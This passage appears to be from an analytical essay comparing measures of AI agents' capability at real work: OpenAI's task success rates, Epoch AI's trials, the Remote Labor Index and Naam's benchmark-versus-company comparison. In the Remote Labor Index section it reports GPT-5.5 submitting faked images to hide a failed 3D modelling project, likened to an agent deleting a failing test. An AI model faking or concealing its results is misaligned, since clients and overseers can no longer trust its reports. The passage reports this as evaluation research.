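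That analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could change the success rate substantially. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 30 succeeded, 35 failed and 35 had no clear outcome. The published success rate would be 30 out of 65, or 46%, while the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%. Tasks with unclear outcomes are also likely to be the ones where an agent gets the least feedback and most needs to judge its own work.

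The rise from March to October could also have come from a change in which tasks researchers gave to agents, as OpenAI cautioned. The September post shows that the mix did change during the year, with a notable increase in monitoring. If agents always succeeded on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference tasks, an increase in monitoring from a fifth of the tasks to half would raise the overall success rate from 36% to 52% without any improvement in the agents.

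The bias could also go the other way, because researchers may trust better agents with harder tasks of the same length, which would lower the success rate and hide some of the progress. OpenAI could remove much of the uncertainty by giving October's agents a random sample of March's tasks. Even without that test, such a large rise in success rates on both groups of tasks makes it likely that agents did improve, though not necessarily by the amount measured.

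### Google and Anthropic count different things

AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code in October 2026, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Agents therefore made about 12% of changes alone, roughly a quarter of OpenAI's share. The two shares are not comparable measures of capability, because OpenAI counts only tasks that a researcher chose to delegate, while Google counts code changes in general. A person may also steer a change because they care about the design, even if the agent could have finished it.

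Anthropic uses a third measure, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "led". The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and some of the ratings behind the figure come from Claude itself.

In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude found out why a data pipeline had broken, repaired it, tested the repair, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer made only that decision. Depending on their definitions, one company might count this as unaided work and another as work that a human steered. Human involvement in a task therefore does not always mean that the agent could not have done it alone.

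### Epoch AI tries to hand over its own work

A trial can avoid some of these problems by giving every model the same tasks and judging them by the same standard. In November 2026, Epoch AI did this with six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, using work its employees do regularly. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard for an employee. Two of the six had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

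In one round of the trial, in October, six models tried 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI listed the requirements an employee's work would have to meet and graded the models against them. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). An employer would have rejected or sent back all of this work.

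Models that score 65% may have met the easier requirements, and meeting all the requirements is much harder than meeting most of them. The score therefore doesn't mean that the models are two thirds of the way to doing the job.

GPT-6 Astra's most revealing failure came in a pilot experiment it ran on other AI models. It set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. The low limit was a mistake in planning or execution, but the more serious failure was in error detection. The missing answers were external feedback, which GPT-6 Astra noticed but did not recognise as a sign of its own mistake, so it never attempted a repair. Our migration agent would make the same kind of mistake if it found invoices without totals and reported that those customers owed nothing.

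Other failures seem to involve planning. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into feasible experiments.

Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style but produced a crowded chart, while a human designer made a simple one. This failure is harder to classify because the finished chart would look the same whether the model thought it was fine or saw the problem and failed to fix it.

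Epoch AI removed basic chart-making from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If it keeps removing tasks that models can do, it could keep finding that no model meets the standard even while AI takes over more of its work. The November result is good evidence that the remaining tasks are still too hard for models, but not that AI can do none of Epoch AI's work.

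### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index applies a client's standard to a much wider range of work. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 real projects by Upwork freelancers. The projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. They took a person a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9 hours, as 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports.

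Human reviewers compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects that pass.

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the latest score, about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In just over a year, the best agent went from failing almost every project to completing two out of five well enough for a paying client. This is some of the best evidence that agents are becoming useful for long, varied jobs, because they are given whole projects and their results are compared with a professional's work.

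Changes to the test setup, as well as better models, contributed to the rise, at least up to July. For that round, the Center for AI Safety gave the agents a new scaffold in which a second agent acted as a demanding client. The second agent opened the files, took screenshots, compared the work with the brief and returned a list of problems. The two agents repeated this until the second agent accepted the work or the budget ran out. The center believes that this loop helped agents use a larger budget to produce better work. Fable 5 also had up to $150 to spend on each project, compared with $50 for the other models, because it costs more to run.

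If that is right, many earlier failures involved mistakes that an agent could repair once another agent had pointed them out. This would suggest that agents were weaker at detecting errors than at repairing them, as in Tyen and colleagues' experiment. However, more attempts and a larger budget could also have improved the results without better detection. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give a single agent the same budget and ask it to check its own work.

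According to a reader's comment on Hong, Burnham and Bye's post, 45.6% of the projects that failed in 2025 were below a professional standard, and another 35.7% were incomplete or had faulty files. An agent should not need much expertise to notice that a file is missing or won't open, so most failures in the second group probably involved poor progress tracking or a lack of checking. Poor quality could mean that the agent lacked the skill, did not notice the problem or could not fix it, and the finished work does not show which.

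Agents sometimes submit bad work even though they have noticed the problem. In a 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of its model. A reviewer could discover this only by opening the model and examining its shape. An agent that fakes an image has probably realised that it can't produce a real one and is hiding the problem, much as a coding agent might remove a failing test.

The Center for AI Safety also tested whether AI could replace the human reviewers. It adjusted AI judges to match people's verdicts on older models, then applied them to newer ones. The judges ranked the new models in roughly the right order but overestimated GPT-5.5's automation rate by a factor of almost three and Opus 4.8's by a factor of about two and a half. To judge a project properly, a reviewer has to open each file in the right software and inspect it as a client would, and agents do this kind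 of work badly.

This is a reason for caution about OpenAI's classifier, because an AI judge that grades newer models more leniently would produce a rising trend even if their work hadn't improved. The classifier's task is easier in one respect, since it checks for evidence of what happened after the agent finished, such as whether an experiment ran, and doesn't have to judge an animation by eye. But OpenAI published nothing in September that shows how often the classifier is wrong.

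### The gap between benchmarks and company records

METR estimates that the strongest models can complete tasks that take people about a working week, while OpenAI's agents fail to complete on their own more than half of tasks that take two to four hours. In the newsletter essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do in real work. Naam compared 80% time horizons from benchmarks with ones calculated from company records. For the same models, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's records and 41 times as long as those from Google's. Naam thinks this is because benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a program can score.

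Naam's benchmark figures are estimates from ECI scores, not METR measurements. This kind of conversion uses models that have both an ECI score and a METR time horizon to estimate time horizons for models that have only an ECI score. For the strongest models available on September 1, it gives an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the company figures are about 12 and 9 minutes. If Naam used the same company figures in both comparisons, the benchmark figures for matching models are between six and seven hours.

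The company figures are surprisingly short for agents that finish almost half of all two-to-four-hour tasks. A rough calculation shows where they could come from. METR's logistic curve needs two points, and OpenAI's two groups of tasks supply them if we treat each group as tasks of one typical length, 2.8 and 5.7 hours:

| Time horizon from OpenAI's success rates | March | October |
|---|---|---|
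| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October result is close to Naam's 12 minutes, so his figure is a reasonable reading of OpenAI's data. But the calculation extends the curve to tasks far shorter than two hours. Under Ord's half-life model, which uses a different curve, a 46% success rate on 2.8-hour tasks implies an 80% time horizon of about 49 minutes. Measured success rates on short tasks would be more reliable than either curve.

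Naam claims that the gap is growing, and found that OpenAI's 80% time horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts and benchmark trends predicted. On the table's rough figures, the 80% time horizon barely changed between March and October, but the 50% time horizon more than doubled. It doubled about every five months, not much slower than the 3.6 months reported for METR's tasks. How far real work lags behind therefore depends heavily on the success rate chosen. A 40-hour working week is about 18 times as long as OpenAI's 50% time horizon.

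### Objections to Naam's comparison

Of the three objections Naam discusses, the one about impossible tasks could explain a large part of the gap. METR knows most of its tasks are possible because people have completed them. But a researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, use a system it can't access, or make a bad idea work. If more than 20% of tasks are impossible, no agent can reach 80% success, no matter how capable it is or how short the tasks are.

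Nobody has published the share of tasks that are impossible, but we can see how much that share would matter by leaving those tasks out of the calculation. The last column compares the results with a benchmark figure of 6.6 hours (33 times 12 minutes).

| Impossible tasks | 80% time horizon on the rest | Benchmark figure is longer by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 minutes | 24 times |
| 15% | 34 minutes | 12 times |
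| 30% | 78 minutes | 5 times |

If impossible tasks are equally common among shorter and longer tasks, as the calculation assumes, they could account for much of the gap but probably not all of it. Refusing an impossible task is also part of working alone. A success rate may count an agent as failing even when it does this well, by quickly reporting that a bug doesn't exist, just as it would if the agent made the serious mistake of spending the night changing code to fix that bug.

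ECI may also be the wrong basis for the comparison, because a single score hides differences between fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model scored 166 overall, but 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Because METR's tasks are mostly in software, a time horizon based on the overall score may be too long. METR's later measurements, however, suggest that the conversion was roughly right. If the ratio between 50% and 80% time horizons in METR's first paper still holds, a 50% time horizon of 40 hours implies an 80% time horizon of roughly 7 to 10 hours, slightly longer than the 6 to 7 hours that Naam's ratios imply.

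The third objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in the comparison. This is plausible because Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra on the Remote Labor Index, but Anthropic's internal evidence is mostly secret. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Even if Anthropic is ahead, that would not explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's models with benchmark estimates for the same models. It would not explain, for example, why OpenAI's models do so much worse at OpenAI than on benchmarks.

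METR's and OpenAI's time horizons may differ partly because METR times people who are new to a project. OpenAI's estimates may refer to its own researchers, who know the code well and would finish sooner. If so, the same agent would have a shorter time horizon in OpenAI's data, even on the same work.

The rules about help differ too. Nobody interrupts an agent during METR's tests, so it has time to notice and repair its mistakes. An OpenAI researcher who sees an agent going wrong is likely to step in at once, and the task then no longer counts as an unaided success, even if the agent would have recovered on its own. In Duan and colleagues' study, agents left alone recovered from about half of their errors. OpenAI could learn how many interventions were necessary by recording why researchers step in and letting a copy of the agent continue from the same point without help.
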